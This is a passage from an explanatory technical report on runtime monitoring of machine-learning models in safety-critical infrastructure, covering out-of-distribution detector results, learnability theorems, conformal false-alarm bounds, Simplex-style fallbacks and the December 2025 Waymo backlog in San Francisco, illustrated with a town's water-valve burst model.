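|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Image check | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Feature check | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Position and feature | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
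| Image and feature | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 14.7% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 12.0% |

Together, the three monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but they also wrongly rejected 31.1% of images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. However, rejecting the same number of images at random would have achieved most of the reduction in undetected errors. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted.

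About 38% of the answers the feature check rejected were wrong, compared with 22% for the position check and 21% for the image check.

The error rate depends partly on a strict definition of success. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines was at least 70% of their combined area, whereas 50% is more usual. The published figures also don't quite agree. The model missed 21.9% of runways and each image contained one runway, so it should have been wrong on at least 21.9% of images.

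Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The position check couldn't detect this, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. The other two monitors behaved very differently:

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Image check: errors missed | Image check: correct answers rejected | Feature check: errors missed | Feature check: correct answers rejected |
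|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild brightening | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The image check missed no errors under severe noise or medium defocus blur because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. The check rejected only about 19% of images with medium frosted blur, the same share as for clean images, although the model's error rate had nearly doubled.

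Under severe noise, the feature check rejected 46% of the correct answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that the check examines the internal values behind each runway the model detects, so it has nothing to examine when noise prevents the model from detecting any.

Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

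### Results on standard benchmarks

Detectors also perform poorly on harder general benchmarks. Li and colleagues tested 14 models that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Detectors based on the models' outputs, including softmax and energy scores, were set to accept 95% of familiar photographs. On average, they also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Results were worse for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right on 96.3% of familiar examples. But a detector based on its output scores also accepted sentence pairs from two other collections as familiar, over 95% of them in one collection and over 92% in the other. A detector using random scores would have accepted 95%.

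Li and colleagues also estimated the best that any detector based on a model's internal features could do. They trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two on the difficult test sets. With the largest model they tried, trained on internet-scale data, it still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

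Using only the most useful features for a particular set of unfamiliar photographs raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. But features chosen for one set could make detection worse on another. If the town tuned its monitor to detect frozen gauges, the monitor might get worse at detecting a new district.

Detection can be easier on sensor data. Lunardi and colleagues' improved Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 97% to 98% on time series. If the scores were normally distributed, even that AUROC would mean a false-alarm rate of roughly 10% to 16% at 95% detection, or 150 to 220 false alarms a day in the town.

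### Do detectors look for the wrong thing?

Guérin and colleagues object that a monitor should stop wrong answers, and that these often come from familiar inputs. Even their simulated perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed some of a model's errors when those images came from new classes. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images came from familiar classes but were too bright, blurred or pixelated.

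Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across 54 combinations of model and test set. The best choice of detector depended on whether they counted model errors or unfamiliar images caught. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead at catching unfamiliar images. The researchers recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch and fitting them only to training examples that the model gets right. Fitting a simple box monitor this way raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%.

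Li and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. A classifier learns only the features that distinguish its own classes. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

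Output scores measure uncertainty about the label, which can be high for a familiar photograph that contains two objects. Model uncertainty, measured for example by disagreement in an ensemble, shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. When Li and colleagues tested one such measure, detection got worse as the training data increased.

Density models don't avoid the problem, because they estimate how common an input is among familiar data without information about unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar values are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar values scores −2 and 2 as equally strange, and its AUROC is about 86%. Scoring higher values as stranger gives 92%, but a developer would have to know that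 unfamiliar values tend to be high to choose that method.

The best reply is that safety claims hold only within the defined ODD, so a system needs to detect when it leaves that domain, as Hodge and colleagues point out. If the supplier has tested the burst model only in mild weather, it has no evidence of how the model performs in frost, so rejecting the model's answer on a frosty night is reasonable even if the answer happens to be right. Written limits also avoid much of Li and colleagues' criticism, because a check that flow is below 150 litres a second doesn't depend on what a classifier has learned.

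A simple bound shows when such a monitor is useful. Let u be the share of unfamiliar inputs, e the model's error rate on familiar ones, and m the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor misses. Even if the model is wrong on every unfamiliar input,

undetected errors ≤ (1 − u) × e + u × m

Suppose e is 1% and m is 5%. On an ordinary day, with u at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1% with or without the monitor, because nearly all errors occur on familiar inputs. If every reading is unfamiliar during a week of hard frost, the bound is 5% with the monitor and 100% without it.

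In the runway experiment, the model's error rate was about 22% outside the position limits and 20% inside them, so the position check was a poor detector of errors. But it did enforce the conditions for which the developers had designed the model. A supplier should test whether its input monitor enforces those conditions, and separately whether another monitor catches errors within them.

### What can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

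*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can, in general, learn to recognise everything unfamiliar from familiar readings alone, however many it is given. The paper calls detection learnable if a method trained only on familiar readings gets ever closer to the best available detector as the number of readings grows. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

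Their central condition is easiest to see when there is only one familiar class. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs. A detector's total error is

R = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

For detection to be learnable, the lowest possible R must equal the same weighted sum of the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate. Accepting every input gives no false alarms, and rejecting every input gives no misses, so each minimum is zero. But if some inputs can come from either distribution, no detector can avoid both kinds of error, and the condition fails. The best decision about those inputs depends on how often unfamiliar ones occur, which can't be learned from familiar data.

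This is why more data would not help the town's monitor recognise a frost that leaves all three readings looking ordinary.

Fang and colleagues' main impossibility results are:

| Assumption about the inputs | Assumption about the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair of distributions is possible | It can both accept and reject inputs | Not learnable |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, with one familiar class | A standard neural network, or a threshold on its softmax or energy score | Not learnable |
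| They never overlap, but any such pair is possible | Limited complexity, able to reject any given input and to accept infinitely many | Not learnable |

The last result applies to most neural networks of a fixed size. Without further assumptions, unfamiliar inputs could lie in any gap between the training examples, and the detector can't distinguish safe gaps from unsafe ones.

Requiring a detector only to rank inputs well, as measured by AUROC, doesn't help much. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for this weaker target.

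Detection is still learnable under narrower assumptions. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough network can learn to tell them apart. The town's readings meet the second condition. With flow in steps of 0.1 litres a second, pressure in steps of 0.01 bar and pump speed in steps of 1%, there are about 121 million combinations within the written limits. But the theorem is about what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and the town has only about a million readings.

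Detection is also possible if the developer can limit the familiar distributions to a finite list and, for each one, a single detector works almost as well as possible against every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Nearest-neighbour detection can succeed if there is a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs and some further conditions hold.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that detection isn't always learnable when familiar and OOD data don't overlap, even if the method can request any number of examples. Detection becomes learnable if the two are separated by a minimum distance, or if their distributions don't overlap and are sufficiently smooth. If the familiar data also lie within a known range, the developer can set the required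 number of examples in advance.

The town's gauges have known ranges, but familiar data can't show that unfamiliar inputs will always differ from it by some minimum distance. If a pressure gauge drifts by 0.01 bar a week, its readings move away from the familiar data gradually, without a gap between the two.

These theorems describe worst cases. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems still rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input. If a vendor promises one, the buyer should ask what assumptions about the inputs the promise depends on.

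### A guarantee on false alarms

False alarms are easier to bound because the supplier has plenty of familiar data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a method that works with any detector's score:

1. Divide the familiar data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Build the detector on the training part.
3. Use the detector to score all n calibration readings.
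4. Score the new reading, and count the calibration readings that are at least as strange.
5. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
6. Raise an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen level t.

For example, if four of 999 calibration readings are at least as strange as the new one, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. This is below a 5% significance level, so the monitor raises an alarm.

If the new reading is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, barring ties. The chance that it lands among the 50 strangest is therefore 5%. In general,

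P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for a familiar reading

The proof requires the calibration readings and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The town's readings aren't exchangeable if the supplier calibrates in summer and uses the monitor in December. The runway experiment shows how badly a threshold can transfer, although its image check wasn't conformal. Its four ranges each excluded 1% of training images, so together they should have flagged at most about 4% of images similar to those, but they flagged 19.1% of clean images of new runways.

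The supplier could draw calibration readings at random from a whole year. The bound would then apply to a random minute of a similar year, not to each hour or season. If night makes up a third of the time, a 5% average could mean 1% during the day and 13% at night.

The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets, while the supplier has only one. With 999 independent calibration readings and a level of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%, or 54 to 93 alarms a day. Novello and colleagues checked the underlying formula with 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the false-alarm rates varied almost exactly as it predicts. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version in which the bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but this version can catch fewer unfamiliar inputs. Novello and colleagues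 apply the same correction to benchmark scores, because a finite test set can make a detector's AUROC or false-alarm rate look better than it is.

P-values that depend on the same calibration readings are not independent. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values to check whether a batch contains anything unusual, assumes that they are. Bates and colleagues show that if a batch has three times as many readings as the calibration set, and both are large, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

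The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure avoids this problem and also addresses the low share of true alarms. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, by requiring stronger evidence when it tests many readings together. Suppose the town applies it to each day's 1,440 readings with a limit of 10%. On a day without unfamiliar readings, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, whereas the original monitor raised 72 false alarms. But to flag just one reading that day, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.1/1,440, or about 0.00007. With n calibration readings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the supplier needs at least 14,399 of them. The result also arrives only at the end of the day, too late to stop the valve from closing.

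None of these methods limits how many unfamiliar readings the monitor misses. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the 5% bound on false alarms and catch only 5% of unfamiliar readings. The supplier can bound misses only by testing the monitor under specific conditions, as in the 300 closed-valve tests, and a bound for closed valves doesn't apply to frost or a faulty gauge.

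## What should a system do after an alarm?

When a runtime monitor rejects a reading, the burst model has no usable output for that minute. The shut-off valve still has to be open or closed, so the system uses a fallback to set its position.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a ground vehicle can stop in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe path to keep flying, such as a circle. Most infrastructure is like the aircraft in that it cannot simply stop. Closing a water valve leaves taps and hydrants dry, but leaving it open feeds the flood if a main has burst. On a power grid, disconnecting a line shifts its load to other lines. If two identical parallel lines carry 60 megawatts each and can each safely carry 100, switching one off puts 120 on the other.

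The safer position can also change from hour to hour. The valve should stay open while a fire crew is drawing on a hydrant, but closing it may be better if the main runs above a busy underpass. The supplier therefore has to choose a fallback for each valve in advance.

### Four fallbacks for the burst model

**Holding the last output** works when only one or two readings are missing. If the last output was "no burst", holding it for an hour is like having no burst detector. If it was a false warning from a failing gauge, holding it keeps the valve closed for no reason. The supplier should set a time limit, perhaps five minutes, after which another fallback takes over.

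**A conservative rule** could close the valve when flow stays above 140 litres a second for three minutes. It needs no training data, and an engineer can test it fully. But it misses small bursts and reacts to large ones only after they have begun. The rule should not rely on the sensor that caused the alarm, because a rule based on pressure fails when the pressure gauge does.

**Reduced function** keeps the model running but takes away its control of the valve. Controllers still see its warnings, marked as unreliable. This prevents the model from closing the valve by mistake, but controllers may find it hard to judge how much to trust the warnings.

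**Handover to an operator** brings in information the model lacks, because the operator can phone a crew, look at a street camera or check whether the fire brigade is using a hydrant. These checks take time, and at the pump's maximum of 150 litres a second, a ten-minute delay could release 90,000 litres into the street.

The town would do best to combine these. After an alarm, the model stops controlling the valve, the flow rule stays active and a controller investigates. The rule limits the damage from a large burst even if nobody answers the alarm.

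This arrangement is close to the official advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise operators to:

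- provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI;
- set thresholds at which the system stops using AI, for example when its performance becomes too poor;
- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop;
- add AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to existing safety and incident procedures;
- ask vendors for the ability to disable AI features.

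They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. The guidance is voluntary and contains no numerical thresholds for switching, so each operator must set its own.

### Switching to a verified backup

Control engineers have a standard design for this problem, called the Simplex architecture. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking and enforcing safety while a system operates. It works as follows:

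1. An unverified controller, such as a machine-learning model, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a simpler backup controller could still keep the plant safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, a switch gives control to the backup, whose safety engineers have already verified.
5. The backup keeps control until the plant meets a condition for returning it.

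The second step matters most because a plant can be within its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A car at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres for this car, so the monitor has to switch to the brakes while the car is still at least that far from the wall.

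Suppose the district behind the town's valve has a small water tower, which drains when the valve closes. Hydrants need a level of at least 2 metres. The backup opens a connection to the next town's network, which takes ten minutes to deliver water, and the level can fall by up to 5 centimetres a minute. A common technique, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to add a margin for how far the plant can move between checks. With one check a minute,

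switching level = 2.0 + 0.05 × (10 + 1) = 2.55 metres

At 2.3 metres the hydrants would still work, but the level could drop to 1.8 before any water arrived.

This monitor doesn't need to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so it also covers some of the errors on familiar inputs that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors miss. For example, if the burst model wrongly closes the valve on an ordinary evening, the backup still protects the hydrants. But the monitor protects only what engineers have expressed as a limit. A water-level rule does nothing about a burst that the model fails to predict, so the town still needs the flow rule.

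Distribution shift can also undermine the backup. If a new district makes the tower drain at 8 centimetres a minute, switching at 2.55 metres lets the level fall to 1.75 metres. A frost might leave the next town short of water too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model of the plant no longer holds once the plant differs significantly from the model. The supplier should recalculate the switching level whenever the network changes.

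The guarantee also requires the monitor and the backup to run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If they share an operating system with the burst model, one crash can stop all three, so separate hardware is safer.

Some backups are too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that verification with checks during operation and prove that the resulting design is safe. These checks take computing time, and a check that finishes late is useless. A system controlling a water tower has plenty of time, but one responding to a fault on a power line may not.

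Switching too early is also a problem, because the plant then runs on its cruder controller more than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing this, which calculates the recoverable states for different conditions in advance and selects the relevant ones during operation. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the control period. The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. They did not test the method on infrastructure, where an accurate model of the plant may be harder to obtain.

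### Preventing rapid switching

If the town returned control to the model as soon as the tower rose above 2.55 metres, the model might close the valve again and the level would fall again. Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid switching chatter and note that it can wear out equipment. In a water network, repeated valve movements can also cause damaging pressure surges.

One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. The backup could take over at 2.55 metres and keep control until the level reaches 3 metres. A minimum time in each mode, such as 30 minutes, also helps, as long as it never delays a switch to the backup. A third option is a latch, which keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met or a person releases it.

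The same applies to OOD alarms. If the Mahalanobis monitor raises an alarm when D² exceeds 20, the supplier could require D² to stay below 14 for an hour before the model regains control of the valve. For a suspected gauge fault, a latch is better, because a broken gauge's readings can return to normal without the gauge being repaired.

### Can a person take over in time?

A warning may achieve little if the operator cannot respond. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned the pilot, and an instructor in another aircraft called three times over the radio. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

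The designers of that system had studied when pilots would act for themselves. In 1995, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. But those pilots were alert and knew what was coming, so the results don't show how long a water controller at 3 a.m. would need to work out what an alarm means before acting.

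Few measurements seem to exist from control rooms that use AI. CISA lists alarm overload and the loss of manual skills as risks but gives no figures for either. The supplier can collect its own measurements by running unannounced drills at different times of day and recording how long controllers take to reach the right decision. The automatic part of the fallback then has to keep the network safe for longer than the slowest response in the drills.

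Even that may be too short when several alarms arrive together. Suppose the supplier runs the burst model in 20 districts, each with one alarm a week, and a controller needs five minutes per alarm. The alarms take only 100 minutes a week in total, but they could all arrive at once on the first morning of hard frost, and the controller would then not get to the last one for 95 minutes.

False alarms add to the load and can lead people to abandon a system. In a study of the F-16 system, one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

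Skill loss is harder to prevent, because the better the model works, the less practice controllers get. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. The town could also have controllers run the network without the model for one shift a month, with the flow rule still active. Keeping a human in the loop, which CISA also advises, helps maintain skills too, but it gives controllers more to do when they already have many alarms to handle.

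### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented recent backlog of this kind involved driverless taxis. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer.

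According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

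The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes by cars that, under the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers as well as stops at dark traffic lights. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, describes the event as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

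SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, that an ambulance lost 40 minutes, and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants but declined to tell the city how many it has per car in operation, so outsiders can't calculate how overloaded the assistants were.

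Waymo had designed its cars to handle a dark traffic light. The problem was that a single power cut darkened many lights at once and triggered requests across the fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

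The case also shows that stopping is a safe fallback for a car only while few cars do it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have to free them in a particular order. A utility's fallbacks can also interfere with one another. If ten districts open their connections to the same neighbouring network at once, none may get enough water.

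Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so cars there no longer need to ask remote workers, according to one of its directors in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Marking areas this way should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote workers stopped a car from making a mistake.

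A fix for one cause may not cover the next. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). For the water supplier, a limit on the number of unanswered alarms would cover more situations than a rule for frost. For example, once five alarms are waiting, the supplier could call in extra staff and stop all the models from controlling their valves.

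### From the alarm to a new model

Once the network is safe, the supplier has to find out what caused the alarm, which requires good records. CISA recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from human users and other machines. The town should also record the monitor's score, the versions of the model and monitor, the valve's position and what the controller did.

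Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing an update strategy before deployment. It should specify the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem. They also want operators to log any violation that would invalidate the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. In the town's case, connecting a new district would be such a violation.

What the supplier does with the recorded readings should depend on the cause:

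| Cause | Response | Use of the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauge reads too high | Repair the gauge | Correct them, or label them as a sensor fault |
| Leak | Repair the pipe | Label them as a leak |
| New district | Keep the fallback until new tests are complete | Add them to the normal training data |
| Hard frost | Keep the fallback until new tests are complete | Add them, with a record of any bursts |
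| Unknown | Keep investigating | Leave them out of training |

The last row is the easiest to neglect. CISA advises operators to keep updating their models with new data, but also warns of "inadvertent data poisoning". A leak detector that retrains after an alarm can learn to treat the leak as normal, and this can also happen without any alarm.

Suppose a gauge drifts upwards by 0.01 bar a week and the monitor raises an alarm when the reading differs from its reference average by 0.2 bar. With a fixed reference, the alarm comes after 20 weeks. If the supplier instead updates the reference every four weeks, using the previous eight weeks of readings, the reference lags the gauge by four to eight weeks. The difference never exceeds 0.08 bar, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even though the gauge is wrong by 0.52 bar after a year.

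The supplier can prevent this by keeping one reference set that it never updates automatically and by regularly comparing the gauge with a second instrument. A person should approve each batch of alarmed readings before it enters the training data. Manual approval is slower than automatic retraining, so the model will handle a genuinely new condition poorly for longer, but the fallback covers that period.

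The supplier should also update the model and its monitor together, so that the monitor doesn't start accepting frosty readings before the model has been trained on them.

The supplier should check that a retrained model still catches the recorded bursts, and run it in shadow operation, before giving it back control of the valve. Testing it in frost could take years, because one cold week may produce 10,000 readings and no bursts. The town would then have reason to keep automatic closure off during the next frost as well.
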